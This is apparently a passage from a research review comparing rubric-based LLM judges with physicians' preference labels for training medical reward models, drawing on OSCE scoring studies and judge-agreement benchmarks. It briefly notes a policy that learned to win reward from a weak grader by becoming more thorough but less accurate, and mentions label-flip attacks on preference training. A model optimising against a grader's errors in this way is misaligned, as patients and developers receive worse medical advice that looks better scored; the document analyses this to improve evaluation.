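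The two scores had a correlation of 0.76, so they shared about 58% of their variance. Part of the other 42% is ordinary measurement error, so it can't be taken as a measure of tacit judgment. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same rater filled in both forms, which probably made the scores more alike. Most examinations used the same global scale at every station but a different checklist at each, which could explain some of the global ratings' greater consistency. Nearly all of the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy, and Ilgen and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for cognitive tasks, which include judging a written medical answer.

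| What was measured | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency across stations, Regehr and colleagues | 0.79 | 0.89 after a checklist, 0.85 without |
| Consistency across stations, pooled by Ilgen and colleagues | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Agreement between raters, pooled by Ilgen and colleagues | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Reliability with experienced OSCE raters, Read and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Reliability with raters new to OSCEs, Read and colleagues | 0.42 | 0.70 |

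### Whether checklists miss expertise

Many medical educators believe that checklist scores don't reflect growing expertise, because experienced doctors skip steps and go straight to what matters. The belief comes mainly from a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues that used only two psychiatry stations. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested it on 27 stations, using the scores of internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations, and the other 13 fitted neither pattern. This is good evidence against a general rule, but all of the candidates were still in training, so the study can't show how doctors with 20 years of practice would score on a checklist.

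In *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues tried to put the missing expertise into a form that examiners could count. They filmed 14 medical students, 14 family medicine residents and 14 family physicians as each interviewed two actors playing patients, then classified everything the interviewers said. Questions made up 76% of the students' utterances and 67% of the physicians'. The order of questions, comments and summaries seemed to change with experience, but only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. Hodges and colleagues concluded that the patterns were too subtle to count and classify.

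This is the closest the OSCE research comes to showing expertise that is hard to put into words. But with groups of only 14, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and the researchers classified each utterance by type without recording whether it was the right question for that patient.

In tests of bedside procedures, the gap between checklist scores and global ratings is large. In *Diagnosing Technical Competence in Six Bedside Procedures*, Walzak, Bacchus and colleagues (2015) had two trained raters judge 218 videos of 47 residents. The raters agreed almost perfectly on who was competent overall, with a kappa between 0.84 and 1.00 depending on the procedure. The checklists passed nearly all of the competent residents but also passed many whom the raters considered incompetent. *Mind the Gap* reports a similar result for procedures that residents performed under supervision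 in a hospital. In one procedure, 94% of residents completed every checklist item, but only 79% also met the standard on the global rating. In another, the figures were 79% and 48%.

Walzak and colleagues used the raters' overall judgment as the standard of competence, so the checklist could not have beaten it. More importantly, the raters recorded why they failed someone, most often citing a clinically significant error. A resident might complete every step of inserting a catheter but touch something unsterile on the way. The raters could describe this kind of failure, but the checklist left it out or gave it too little weight. Much of the advantage of global ratings may come from knowledge that a better checklist could include.

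The quality of the instrument also affects how checklists compare with global ratings in other settings. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports a correlation of only 0.19 between checklist scores and the global rating for 144 residents on an emergency care course. But that checklist was unreliable, which limits how strongly its scores could correlate with any other measure. *Comparison of checklist and anchored global rating instruments* reports that in simulated pediatric emergencies, a checklist and a global scale with a description for each grade performed about equally well, with agreement between raters above 0.9 for both.

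Canada's specialist examinations have moved from checklists to global ratings. *Competence by Design* explains that global ratings reward thoughtful answers, but that completeness may be a better aim for junior learners. Like a checklist, a rubric for AI answers risks rewarding completeness. Mahmoud and colleagues found this when their policy became more thorough but less accurate after training.

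### Whether the rater has to be an expert

Regehr and colleagues' conclusion applies to global ratings by experts, and all of their examiners were qualified surgeons. The raters were also physicians in most of the studies that Ilgen and colleagues combined. Neither paper shows how well a layperson would do with a global scale.

The veterinary study by Read and colleagues seems to address this because it compares "expert" with "novice" raters, though the novices were new to rating OSCEs, not to veterinary medicine. With one rater and four stations, the experts' reliability was 0.69 for global ratings and 0.51 for checklists, while the novices' was 0.50 and 0.28. The experts were more reliable with both methods, and the novices gained at least as much from the global scale. The two groups also came from different schools, and the experts' school had developed the stations. Every rater completed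 the checklist first, which may have made their global ratings more consistent.

Differences in strictness between the experts accounted for 15.6% of the variance in their global scores, compared with 3.9% in their checklist scores. Preference labels avoid this problem because a rater's general strictness cancels out in a comparison.

Some medical schools already use the actors who play patients as examiners, to save physicians' time. *Can standardized patients replace physicians as OSCE examiners?* (McLaughlin, Gregor and colleagues) notes the concern that these actors have too little training to judge competence. Ilgen and colleagues point out that a checklist suits such raters because it shows someone unfamiliar with the task what to look for. An LLM judge with a detailed rubric is in a similar position. If the judge gives an overall preference instead, the OSCE research supports trusting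 that preference only to the extent that the judge has an expert's sense of quality.

### Error, or another valid view

If experts judge by more than they can write down, some of their disagreement may be legitimate, though examiners have usually treated it as error. *Enhancing Objective Structured Clinical Examinations through visualisation of checklist scores* (Tavakol and Pinner, 2018) shows results from three examiners at the same station. One rated two students "Fail" overall although they passed on the checklist, and another rated some students "Good" although they failed on it. Tavakol and Pinner suggest showing examiners such results so that they can adjust their expectations, but the checklist could equally have been wrong about those students.

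*Seeing the 'black box' differently* (2014) reviews the main explanations of why examiners differ. They may apply the criteria incorrectly, which training should correct. Like any human observer, they may also be swayed by irrelevant circumstances, such as having just seen an unusually good candidate. Or, as experts, they may draw on different experience to interpret a complicated performance, and several of their interpretations can be reasonable.

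Studies of training give little support to the first explanation. *Effect of rater training on reliability and accuracy of mini-CEX scores* (Cook, Dupras and colleagues, 2009) reports a randomized trial of a workshop for physicians who use the mini-CEX, a short form for rating a trainee's encounter with a patient. The physicians felt more confident afterwards, but their ratings became neither more reliable nor more accurate. Their agreement on live encounters rose from 0.18 to 0.34, but the typical size of the rating errors stayed about the same, so the rise probably reflects a wider spread of performances. Schmitt and colleagues' detailed grading manual had not produced agreement among dental examiners either.

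There is some direct evidence that physicians' ratings can differ for legitimate reasons. *More Consensus Than Idiosyncrasy* (Gingerich, van der Vleuten and colleagues, 2014) asked 48 physicians to watch videos of up to seven residents, rate them and describe their impressions of each. Other participants then sorted the descriptions by similarity. The impressions of each resident fell into two to five groups, and the group a physician fell into explained 9% to 57% of the variance in ratings, 32% on average. Sorting the physicians into four groups at random would explain about 6% to 9%, so the average is well above chance. It may still overstate how much impressions shape ratings, because a physician who has just given a low mark will tend to write a critical description.

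Gingerich, Ramlo and colleagues (2017) examined what the groups disagreed about in a follow-up, *Inter-rater variability as mutual disagreement*. Physicians rated filmed performances, then arranged a set of statements from most consistent with their impression to most contrary to it. Several physicians typically shared each point of view. Some views gave most importance to rapport with the patient, others to medical skill, and others to both. Physicians rarely disagreed about how to interpret a specific trainee behavior.

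In a rubric, this would mean that physicians agree on which criteria an answer meets but weight them differently. Suppose answer C is medically stronger and answer D is kinder, and 60% of physicians choose C because they care more about the medicine, while the rest choose D. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favor of C. It would fit the same difference if every physician were nearly indifferent and chose C 60% of the time, so the reward model can't distinguish firm disagreement among physicians from a slight preference they all share.

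Asking the same physicians again after a few weeks would help separate error from legitimate disagreement. Physicians will often reverse a careless choice but will usually repeat one that reflects a settled view. A repeated choice can still be wrong, but it should not count as random noise.

### What a preference carries and a rubric does not

The difference between the two kinds of signal can be written as a small change to the Bradley–Terry formula. Let s(x) be the value of answer x according to the rubric, on the same scale as the reward, and t(x) whatever else the clinician sees in it. Then

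P(A preferred to B) = σ([s(A) − s(B)] + [t(A) − t(B)])

A rubric supplies only the first bracket. Suppose two answers about the first seizure both recommend the scan and the EEG, so the rubric scores them equally, but 77 of 100 neurologists prefer the one that conveys the urgency better. The first bracket is 0 and the second is about 1.2. A reward model trained on the neurologists' choices can learn this difference even if none of them mentions urgency. Training on the rubric alone would not push the policy toward either answer.

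Besides clinical insight, the term t(x) contains everything else that affects the choice, such as a liking for neat layout or the effects of a long shift, and the preference label does not separate them. Each label records only one choice, so the reward model needs many pairs with the same tacit feature to learn it, and the feature has to leave some trace in the text. By contrast, a rubric criterion is written once and applies to every answer to that question.

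A clinician who labels pairs of written answers also uses less tacit knowledge than one who examines a patient. Pallor and labored breathing can't prompt a gut feeling if the question doesn't mention them. Replacing this clinician with a machine therefore loses less than Polanyi's X-ray example might suggest, but it could still lose the clinician's sense of how a description of a patient, and a piece of advice, would work out in practice.

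Broader criteria can let graders use some of this tacit judgment. "Conveys appropriate urgency" leaves the grader to decide what is appropriate, much as a global scale does. A physician can draw on tacit judgment to decide, but an LLM judge has only the wording of the criterion and what it learned about urgency in training. Physicians who revise a rubric drafted by a model, as in ClinAlign, can add the criteria they are able to state, but the grader still has to supply the judgment they can't put into words.

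### Whether a language model has the same unstated knowledge

The obvious reply is that language models also learn patterns that nobody has stated. Cheng argues that they succeeded where expert systems failed because they store knowledge implicitly in billions of numbers instead of needing explicit rules. Cheng compares their training to an apprenticeship, in which the learner practices and a master says "wrong" or "yes" until the skill forms.

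The reply is right that an LLM judge can go beyond its rubric. The judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment reversed their preference without the rubric, so they evidently had some standard of quality that was not in it.

This standard may not be the clinician's. Cheng's essay offers an argument but no experiment, and the apprenticeship comparison has a gap here. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word in a text, so it learns what people tend to write. Doctors' writing can reveal habits that they never describe, such as how a referral letter changes when the writer is worried. But the model also learns from a vast amount of text by people who have never treated a patient, and an answer that resembles good medical writing may still be poor advice. When the model then labels preferences for another model, no clinician corrects it.

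High overall agreement between an LLM judge and clinicians would not show that the judge has their unstated knowledge, because most pairs of answers probably differ in ways that a rubric could state. A better test would use pairs that score equally on a physician-written rubric but for which clinicians still tend to prefer the same answer. If 77% of clinicians favor the same answer in each pair, two randomly chosen clinicians will agree about 65% of the time, and a judge that always picks the majority's choice will agree with a randomly chosen clinician 77% of the time. A judge with none of the clinicians' unstated knowledge should agree with a randomly chosen clinician about 50% of the time if the two answers have the same length and layout.

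Researchers could then change one detail in the question, such as by adding that the patient "has not been himself" since the seizure. If clinicians and the judge both switch to the more urgent answer, and this holds across many such details that the judge's instructions don't mention, the judge has probably learned something close to the clinicians' pattern. A judge that only prefers cautious language would favor the urgent answer both before and after the change.

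A judge that matches clinicians can still be wrong. The gut-feeling studies compared the doctors' feeling with what later happened to the children. The feeling was often a false alarm, and a judge that had learned it perfectly would have learned the false alarms too.

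## Where machine judges depart from physicians

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its assessments with clinicians' assessments of the same answers. In an early example, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 questions in their field. GPT-4 shared the dietitians' overall preference 64% of the time and the psychologists' 60%, while the experts agreed with one another 75% and 72% of the time. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by four percentage points in each field. Laypeople agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time. In their written reasons, the experts often cited harmful or inaccurate advice that GPT-4 had overlooked, and GPT-4 tended to favor the more detailed answer.

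GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages are out of date. *Med-RewardBench*, by Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), also used pairs of answers to 1,026 questions about medical images. Open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters matched the choices of general practitioners about 51% to 65% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. In most of the newer comparisons below, the judge gives a score or a verdict on a single criterion, so they test how well judges grade answers more directly than how well they label preferences.

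### Eight judges on five clinical tasks

*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compares eight LLM judges with physicians on five tasks. Its dataset, GRAND-ROUNDS, contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given, mostly in published studies, to 5,250 answers from 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The judges received the same rubrics as the physicians but no examples of physicians' scores.

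Two of the five tasks were diagnosing published case reports and diagnosing real emergency patients, both scored from 0 to 5. The other three were "landmark" diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, decisions about managing patients, and consultation notes. A judge counted as agreeing with the physicians if its score was within one point of theirs on the diagnosis scale, or within 10% on the other rubrics.

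| Task | Physicians with each other | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 | PrecepTron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case reports | 92% | 74% | 83% | 87% | 92% |
| Landmark diagnostic cases | 67% | 28% | 68% | 30% | 61% |
| Management cases | 95% | 84% | 80% | 71% | 80% |
| Consultation notes | 77% | 82% | 78% | 75% | 81% |
| Emergency patients | 88% | 91% | 86% | 87% | 91% |

Buckley and colleagues trained one judge, PrecepTron, themselves and also tested three frontier models. The best frontier model on each task matched the physicians' agreement with each other on three tasks and fell short on two, but it was not always the same model. A developer who used Claude Opus for every task would have done well on notes and emergency patients but fallen 39 points short of the physicians' level on the landmark cases. GPT-5 didn't reach the physicians' level on any task. The five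 open models usually fell further short and were just as uneven across tasks. Gemma-3-12B scored 55% on the landmark cases, higher than Claude Opus and GPT-5, but only 17% on the management cases.

The results also depend on the statistic. Buckley and colleagues calculated a version of kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. On the management cases, Claude Opus had a kappa of 0.88 and the physicians 0.90, so the 11-point gap in the table nearly disappears. This may be partly because the percentages compare total scores for a whole case, while kappa compares scores on single questions. On the landmark cases, by contrast, Gemini looks as good as the physicians by percentage, but its kappa was 0.80 against their 0.92.

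Both of these tasks rest on very few patients. After Buckley and colleagues set aside two cases from each for training, four landmark cases and three management cases remained. These cases had hundreds of scored answers, but a judge that gets one of three cases wrong will misjudge many answers. The results for the published case reports and emergency patients rest on many more patients.

### Harsh on one task, lenient on the next

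On the published case reports, Claude Opus gave 71% of the available marks on average and the physicians gave 88%. On the emergency patients, it gave 82% and the physicians 78%. The two tasks use the same scale, so its wording can't explain why Claude Opus was harsher than the physicians on one task and more lenient on the other. Gemini was also harsher on the case reports (77%) but more lenient on the consultation notes, where it gave 91% and the physicians 86%. GPT-5 was harsher on the case reports (80%) and even more so on the landmark cases, where it gave 59% and the physicians 74%. None of the three systematically favored answers from its own model on the four tasks where Buckley and colleagues could check.

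Adjusting the marks corrects for an OSCE examiner who is about equally strict throughout, but a judge whose strictness changes with the task needs a new adjustment for each task. In a preference label, strictness cancels out only if the judge is equally strict with both answers. A judge that is harsher on brief answers than on long ones, for example, will sometimes pick the wrong answer.

### Teaching a judge one panel's standard

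Buckley and colleagues built PrecepTron from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Each task supplied 2 to 46 training cases, but one case can have many scored answers. The two landmark cases came with 93 scored answers.

Agreement with physicians rose by 4 to 15 points on all five tasks. The largest gain was on the landmark cases, from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron agreed with physicians as closely as they agreed with each other on the case reports, notes and emergency patients. A hospital can run it on a single graphics processor without sending patient data elsewhere.

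Putting physicians' scores into the prompt was much less dependable. With five scored examples, Qwen3-32B's agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. GEPA, a program that searches for better prompts, lowered agreement on the management cases from 72% to 63%. Combining judges didn't solve the problem either. The average of the three frontier models agreed with physicians on only 44% of the landmark answers, because it combined Gemini's scores with the much lower scores of the other two.

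The physicians' scores evidently contained information that the rubric did not. This could be tacit judgment or simply how generously this panel scored, which a model can learn from a few dozen scores. The experiment doesn't separate the two.

A judge can also reach high agreement by learning which scores are common. Physicians gave mostly high marks, so Buckley and colleagues repeated the rarer low-scoring answers during training. Without this step, agreement on consultation notes hardly changed, but kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51 because the judge gave the most common scores more often. Even with the step, PrecepTron had a lower kappa on emergency patients than the untrained model (0.60 against 0.68), although its percentage agreement was higher.

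A judge that closely reproduces a panel's scores also reproduces its faults. In another experiment, Buckley and colleagues showed GPT-5 only the first few words of each case and had PrecepTron score its diagnoses. One case began with a 70-year-old woman who had a racing heart and fatigue. GPT-5 listed an overactive thyroid with an irregular heartbeat and two other rhythm disorders. The correct diagnosis was a hole between her esophagus and the sac around her heart, caused by an earlier procedure for her irregular heartbeat. PrecepTron gave the list full marks, so a policy trained with it would get the full reward for the same wrong answer. Buckley and colleagues call the score borderline and suggest that the physicians whose scores PrecepTron learned from may have been lenient.

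### A judge that always says "met"

A single agreement figure can fail to show that a judge is useless. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar and the search for a judge to evaluate it. Ren had five models grade 6,853 HealthBench items, each consisting of a question, an answer and a criterion that physicians had already marked as met or not met. The table covers the items on which the physicians agreed, and its last column is the average of the two before it.

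| Judge | Overall agreement | Agreement on "met" | Agreement on "not met" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% | 70% |
| Nemotron-253B | 87.4% | 92.9% | 55.3% | 74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.1% | 80.7% | 69.5% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% | 76% |

A program that marks every criterion as met agrees with the physicians 85.2% of the time, more often than three of the five models do. It would be useless as a source of reward, because every answer would get the same verdicts and the policy would learn nothing. Llama-4 Maverick has the highest overall agreement, but it marks as met more than half of the criteria that physicians marked as not met.

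GPT-5 catches the most failures, but it also raises many false alarms and comes last on overall agreement. By these figures, physicians had accepted about two-thirds of the criteria that GPT-5 rejected. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b partly because it marked criteria as met nearly as often as physicians did. Its rate was 3.8 points below theirs, while GPT-5's was almost 19 points below. That choice is reasonable for reporting average scores, but two graders can pass the same share of criteria without passing the same ones, and gpt-oss-120b still marked about a third of the failures as met.

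Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, but it can still miss a judge's tendency to favor one of them. In *ClinConsensus*, two separate groups of physicians graded the same answers, with each group making 82,500 decisions. The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.77 across the 11 models that wrote the answers. As a judge, GPT-5.1 scored 0.78 against one group and 0.74 against the other, so it appears to agree with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. However, it marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups. The physicians' disagreements with each other largely balanced out, but when GPT-5.1 disagreed with them, it mostly chose "not met".

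### Comparing a judge with a settled verdict

Several studies report machine judges that agree with physicians more than physicians agree with one another. This can happen even if the judge is no better than a physician. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Two physicians graded a model's answer to each, and a group centered on physicians settled their disagreements to produce a reference verdict. Nine versions of LLM judges scored between 0.80 and 0.85 against the reference on balanced F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". The two physicians scored 0.76 against each other.

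The judges had an easier test because they were compared with the reference, while the physicians were compared with each other, so the physicians' figure includes the errors of both. A fairer comparison would match each physician with the reference too. The physicians gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items. If the reference matched both physicians whenever they agreed and one of them whenever they disagreed, the average physician matched it on 75.6% + 24.4% / 2 = 87.8% of items. F1 and percentage agreement are close here because met and unmet criteria were about equally common, so by this estimate the average physician did slightly better than the best judge. The estimate favors the physicians, because their own verdicts went into the reference. The best judges are probably about as good as one physician on this task, and the data don't show that they are better.

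The same caution applies to GRAND-ROUNDS. Buckley and colleagues compared each judge with the physicians' final or average score where one existed, but compared physicians with each other in pairs.

Hisada and colleagues also show how a judge can apply a rubric faithfully and still give the wrong verdict. They graded 18 models with two Japanese rubrics, one that was only translated and one that physicians had adapted to Japanese medicine. Both ranked the models similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. But on consultations whose text was the same in both versions, 17.7% of verdicts on reworded criteria changed, compared with 7.3% when the judge regraded unchanged criteria.

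In one consultation about chest pain, the translated rubric required the answer to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers met this criterion, but 48 did when it was changed to require the Japanese number. Errors like this do limited damage to a ranking because they affect all the models similarly. In training, they would withhold reward from an answer that correctly tells a patient in Japan to call 119.

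### Judges that agree with one another

Disagreement among LLM judges could show which rubric criteria need improving, without the expense of physicians' labels. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*, using five judges from three companies. They split each rubric into small criteria, found the ones on which the judges disagreed most, and had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite them more clearly. The procedure used no human labels. For comparison, they had the same model rewrite an equal number of other, randomly chosen criteria.

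On a collection of news summaries, rewriting the disputed criteria raised the judges' agreement with one another from 0.58 to 0.65 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for more than two raters. Rewriting the random criteria barely changed it. But rewriting the disputed criteria did not detectably change the judges' agreement with human experts. The estimated change was −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021) on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with the experts was slightly higher after rewriting the random criteria, at 0.52 compared with 0.50 under the original rubric.

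A likely reason is that an unclear criterion can be read in several ways. The model that rewrites it has to pick one reading, and without human labels it has no way to identify the one the experts meant. The judges then converge on that reading whether or not it is right.

This result is about news summaries and may not carry over to medicine. On HealthBench, the rewriting didn't significantly change the judges' agreement with one another or with physicians. That test was weak because the rewriting changed only 5 of 34 criteria, which covered 15% of the graded items. The judges' agreement with one another was also low to begin with, at 0.38.

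A machine judge can read an answer correctly and still record the wrong verdict. Before the main experiment, Han and Kim tried the judges on invented examples. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that an answer had asked for more information and therefore failed, but then recorded the criterion as met. Another company's model made the same mistake, so two judges can agree on a verdict that is the opposite of the correct one.

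### The alternative annotator test

None of these figures establishes how much agreement is enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a rule for deciding this in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. An LLM passes the test if it represents a panel of people at least as well as one of the panel's own members does, after an allowance for the money and effort the LLM saves.

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the LLM labels them too.
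2. The researchers set one person aside. For each item, they compare how many of the remaining people agree with the LLM and how many agree with the person set aside.
3. They calculate ρ(LLM), the share of items on which the LLM did at least as well as that person, and ρ(person), the share on which the person did at least as well as the LLM. Ties count for both.
4. The LLM beats that person if ρ(LLM) > ρ(person) − ε by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε is usually 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts.
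5. The researchers repeat this for every member of the panel and correct for having run several tests. The LLM passes if it beats at least half of the members.

Suppose three neurologists and an LLM each choose the better answer in 100 pairs about first seizures, and researchers compare the LLM with the first neurologist by checking which of them agrees with the other two. The LLM and the first neurologist make the same choice in 60 pairs. In another 12 they differ, but the other two neurologists are split. All 72 of these pairs are ties. In the remaining 28, the other two both agree with the LLM in 10 and with the first neurologist in 18. Ties count for both, so ρ(LLM) = (60 + 12 + 10) / 100 = 0.82 and ρ(person) = (60 + 12 + 18) / 100 = 0.90.

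The LLM did worse than the neurologist by 0.08, but with the 0.2 allowance for experts, this counts as a statistically significant win for the LLM. If the results for the other two neurologists were similar, the LLM would pass, but only because of the allowance.

The allowance, ε, is largest for experts because replacing them saves the most. In medicine, experts' judgment also matters most for safety, so the standard setting is most lenient where a mistake can do the most harm. But Calderon and colleagues say that the consequences of errors should influence the choice of ε and that researchers can require more wins in high-stakes fields. A medical developer would have good reason to choose a smaller ε and require more wins.

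The test also rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as "A is better", the ideal judge under this test always gives the panel's majority verdict. If 60% of physicians prefer the medically stronger answer and 40% the kinder one, a judge that always chooses the stronger answer is perfect by this standard, although its labels leave out the minority's view. Calderon and colleagues suggest changes to the test for tasks in which minority opinions matter.

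Rare verdicts are a problem here too. In one set of summaries, experts gave the top score for factual consistency 89% of the time. The small model Mistral-7B did best on this measure because it also gave mostly top scores. Calderon and colleagues recommend giving rare labels more weight in such cases, which would also expose a judge that marks every criterion as met.

### What a judge can see of an OSCE

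Scoring a student in an OSCE is harder than scoring a written answer because much of the performance is speech and movement. Buckley and colleagues cite Jamieson and colleagues (2024) as an earlier use of LLM judges for OSCE scoring, but that study concerns the notes that medical students write after seeing the patient. The notes let a judge check which symptoms the student asked about and what the student concluded, but not whether the student interrupted the patient or held the stethoscope in the right place.

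Related tasks give some indirect evidence about the different skills. History-taking looks the most promising, because much of it ends up as text. On the consultation notes in GRAND-ROUNDS, Claude Opus agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.81 versus 0.83).

The evidence on communication is more mixed. One of the ten datasets in Calderon and colleagues' study contains experts' ratings of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. All six LLM judges passed the alternative annotator test on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the ten aspects rated. Those four often depended on emotional intelligence or an understanding of the teenager's situation. The conversations were also written, so they lacked tone of voice and facial expression.

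To assess physical skills, a judge must follow events on video, such as a glove touching something unsterile before a catheter goes in. The closest evidence from Calderon and colleagues concerns still photographs of skin lesions. The judges passed the test for color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. The models tested date from 2024, and current ones may do considerably better. Even so, good results on notes don't justify trusting a judge to assess a suturing station.

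### What matching one physician leaves untested

The best argument for machine judges is that they should be compared with a single physician. Many medical labels come from one physician, and another would often dispute the verdict. The best frontier judges reached the physicians' level of agreement on three of the five GRAND-ROUNDS tasks. In *ClinConsensus*, a small judge trained on physicians' labels did even better, predicting the verdicts of two groups of physicians better than either group predicted the other's. Its macro-F1 was 0.84 with the first group and 0.81 with the second, while the two groups' agreement with each other averaged 0.77. The test used answers from models that were not in the judge's training data, though that data may have included the same patient cases and criteria.

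Different physicians make partly different mistakes, so averaging their labels makes the result more reliable. A machine can therefore match one physician on each label without matching many physicians across the thousands of labels a training set needs. Physicians' labels may still be worth buying, even if a machine can supply a label as good as one physician's for a fraction of the price.

Asking one judge three times brings no comparable gain. When Han and Kim had their judges grade the same HealthBench items repeatedly with the original rubric, the verdict differed between two runs in 0% to 9% of comparisons, depending on the judge. The second and third labels therefore mostly repeat the first, including its mistakes. Using several different models helps more, but only to the extent that their mistakes differ. Agreement figures don't measure whether shared mistakes do more damage in training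 than scattered ones.

The comparisons also use answers that were not optimized to score well with the judge. Training pushes the policy toward answers the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake, as happened with the weak grader in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. A judge that agreed with a physician at the start of training might no longer do so by the end. To check, clinicians would also have to grade answers from late in the run, without seeing the judge's scores.

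## What label errors do to a reward model

A reward model can tolerate many random label errors, but far fewer errors can skew it if they are all biased in the same direction. Both results follow from the Bradley–Terry formula.

### Errors that fall at random

Suppose a share p of clinicians would prefer answer A, and each label then flips to the other answer with probability ε. A label favors A if the clinician chose A and the label did not flip, or if the clinician chose B and it did:

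p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½). As long as ε is below one half, the answer that most clinicians prefer still wins, but by a smaller margin. In the first-seizure example, 77% of neurologists chose the answer recommending a scan, which gave a score difference of 1.2. If 20% of labels flip, the share falls to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.77 ≈ 66% and the difference to 0.67.

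Label errors increase the number of labels needed to measure the original preference with the same precision. Recovering p from p′ means dividing by 1 − 2ε, which also enlarges the chance error. Because chance error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, the number needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − 2ε)². That is 1.6 times as many labels at ε = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4, while at 0.5 the labels contain no information about the original preference.

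*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model. It also proposes a correction for a known flip rate, which works for reward models too. In one test, language models completed movie reviews and earned a higher reward for a more positive tone. With clean labels, the policy trained by RLHF earned an average reward of 0.99. When each label had a 40% chance of flipping, it earned 0.78 without the correction and 0.94 with it.

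Without such a correction, random label errors shrink large score differences more than small ones, and collecting more labels doesn't fix this. If 99% of clinicians prefer one answer, the true score difference is 4.6, but flipping 20% of the labels reduces it to 1.35. The dangerous answer in such a pair should lose by almost four times as much as the weaker answer in the seizure example, but after the flips it loses by only twice as much.

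Error rates also vary from case to case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that there is more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Uneven error rates shrink some margins more than others, but the better answer still scores higher wherever the flip rate is below one half. If the rate exceeds one half for some kind of case, the error is systematic and the worse answer scores higher in those cases.

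### Errors that lean the same way

Now suppose that an LLM judge scores each answer as an expert would, plus a bias b that depends on the answer. Its labels then follow

P(judge prefers A) = σ([r(A) − r(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)])

where r is the expert's score. This is still a Bradley–Terry model, so a reward model can fit it perfectly, but what it learns is r + b. Nothing in the judge's labels separates the two parts.

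Suppose a question about a first seizure leaves out the patient's age. One response is a short request for the missing facts, and the other is a long answer covering every possibility. Clinicians favor the short response by a log-odds margin of 0.8, so 69% of them prefer it. If the judge's bias toward length adds 1.2 to the long answer's score, the margin becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the judge picks the short response only 40% of the time.

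With 100 of the judge's labels on pairs like this, the short answers would win a majority by chance about 2% of the time, and with 10,000 they would almost never do so. More labels therefore make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. By contrast, if clinicians supplied the labels and 20% were flipped at random, 61% would still favor the short answer.

Xia and colleagues warn that mixing a small number of human comparisons into a large set of machine labels does not generally correct the bias. In this example, clinicians would have to supply more than a third of all the labels before the short answer won a majority. Developers can use expert labels more efficiently by estimating the bias from them and subtracting it.

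Corrections designed for random errors also work less well when the errors follow a pattern. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a method that gives suspicious labels less weight. Compared with standard DPO, it lowered the relative error of the fitted model by 0.25 when labels flipped at random, but by only 0.14 when flips depended on features of the answers. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a correction that performed well on random flips lost its advantage when an attacker chose which labels to flip. A biased judge's errors aren't deliberate, but they also cluster on particular cases.

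Human labelers can share a bias too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that stressful or distressing working conditions may shift raters' preferences, but they have not yet measured the effect. Independent, balanced shifts would average out like random errors, whereas a shift in the same direction among most raters would end up in the reward. If the hypothesis is right, a panel of exhausted physicians could add its own bias to the formula above.

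### Equal agreement, different reward models

In a simplified example where the experts are unanimous, two judges each label 1,000 pairs, 100 of which concern urgent cases. Each judge agrees with the experts on 900 pairs. One makes its errors at random, while the other gets every urgent case wrong and all the rest right.

| Judge | Errors on 900 routine pairs | Errors on 100 urgent pairs | Reward model on urgent cases |
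|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random | 90 | 10 | Scores the better answer higher, by about 2.2 |
| Errs on urgent cases | 0 | 100 | Scores the worse answer higher |

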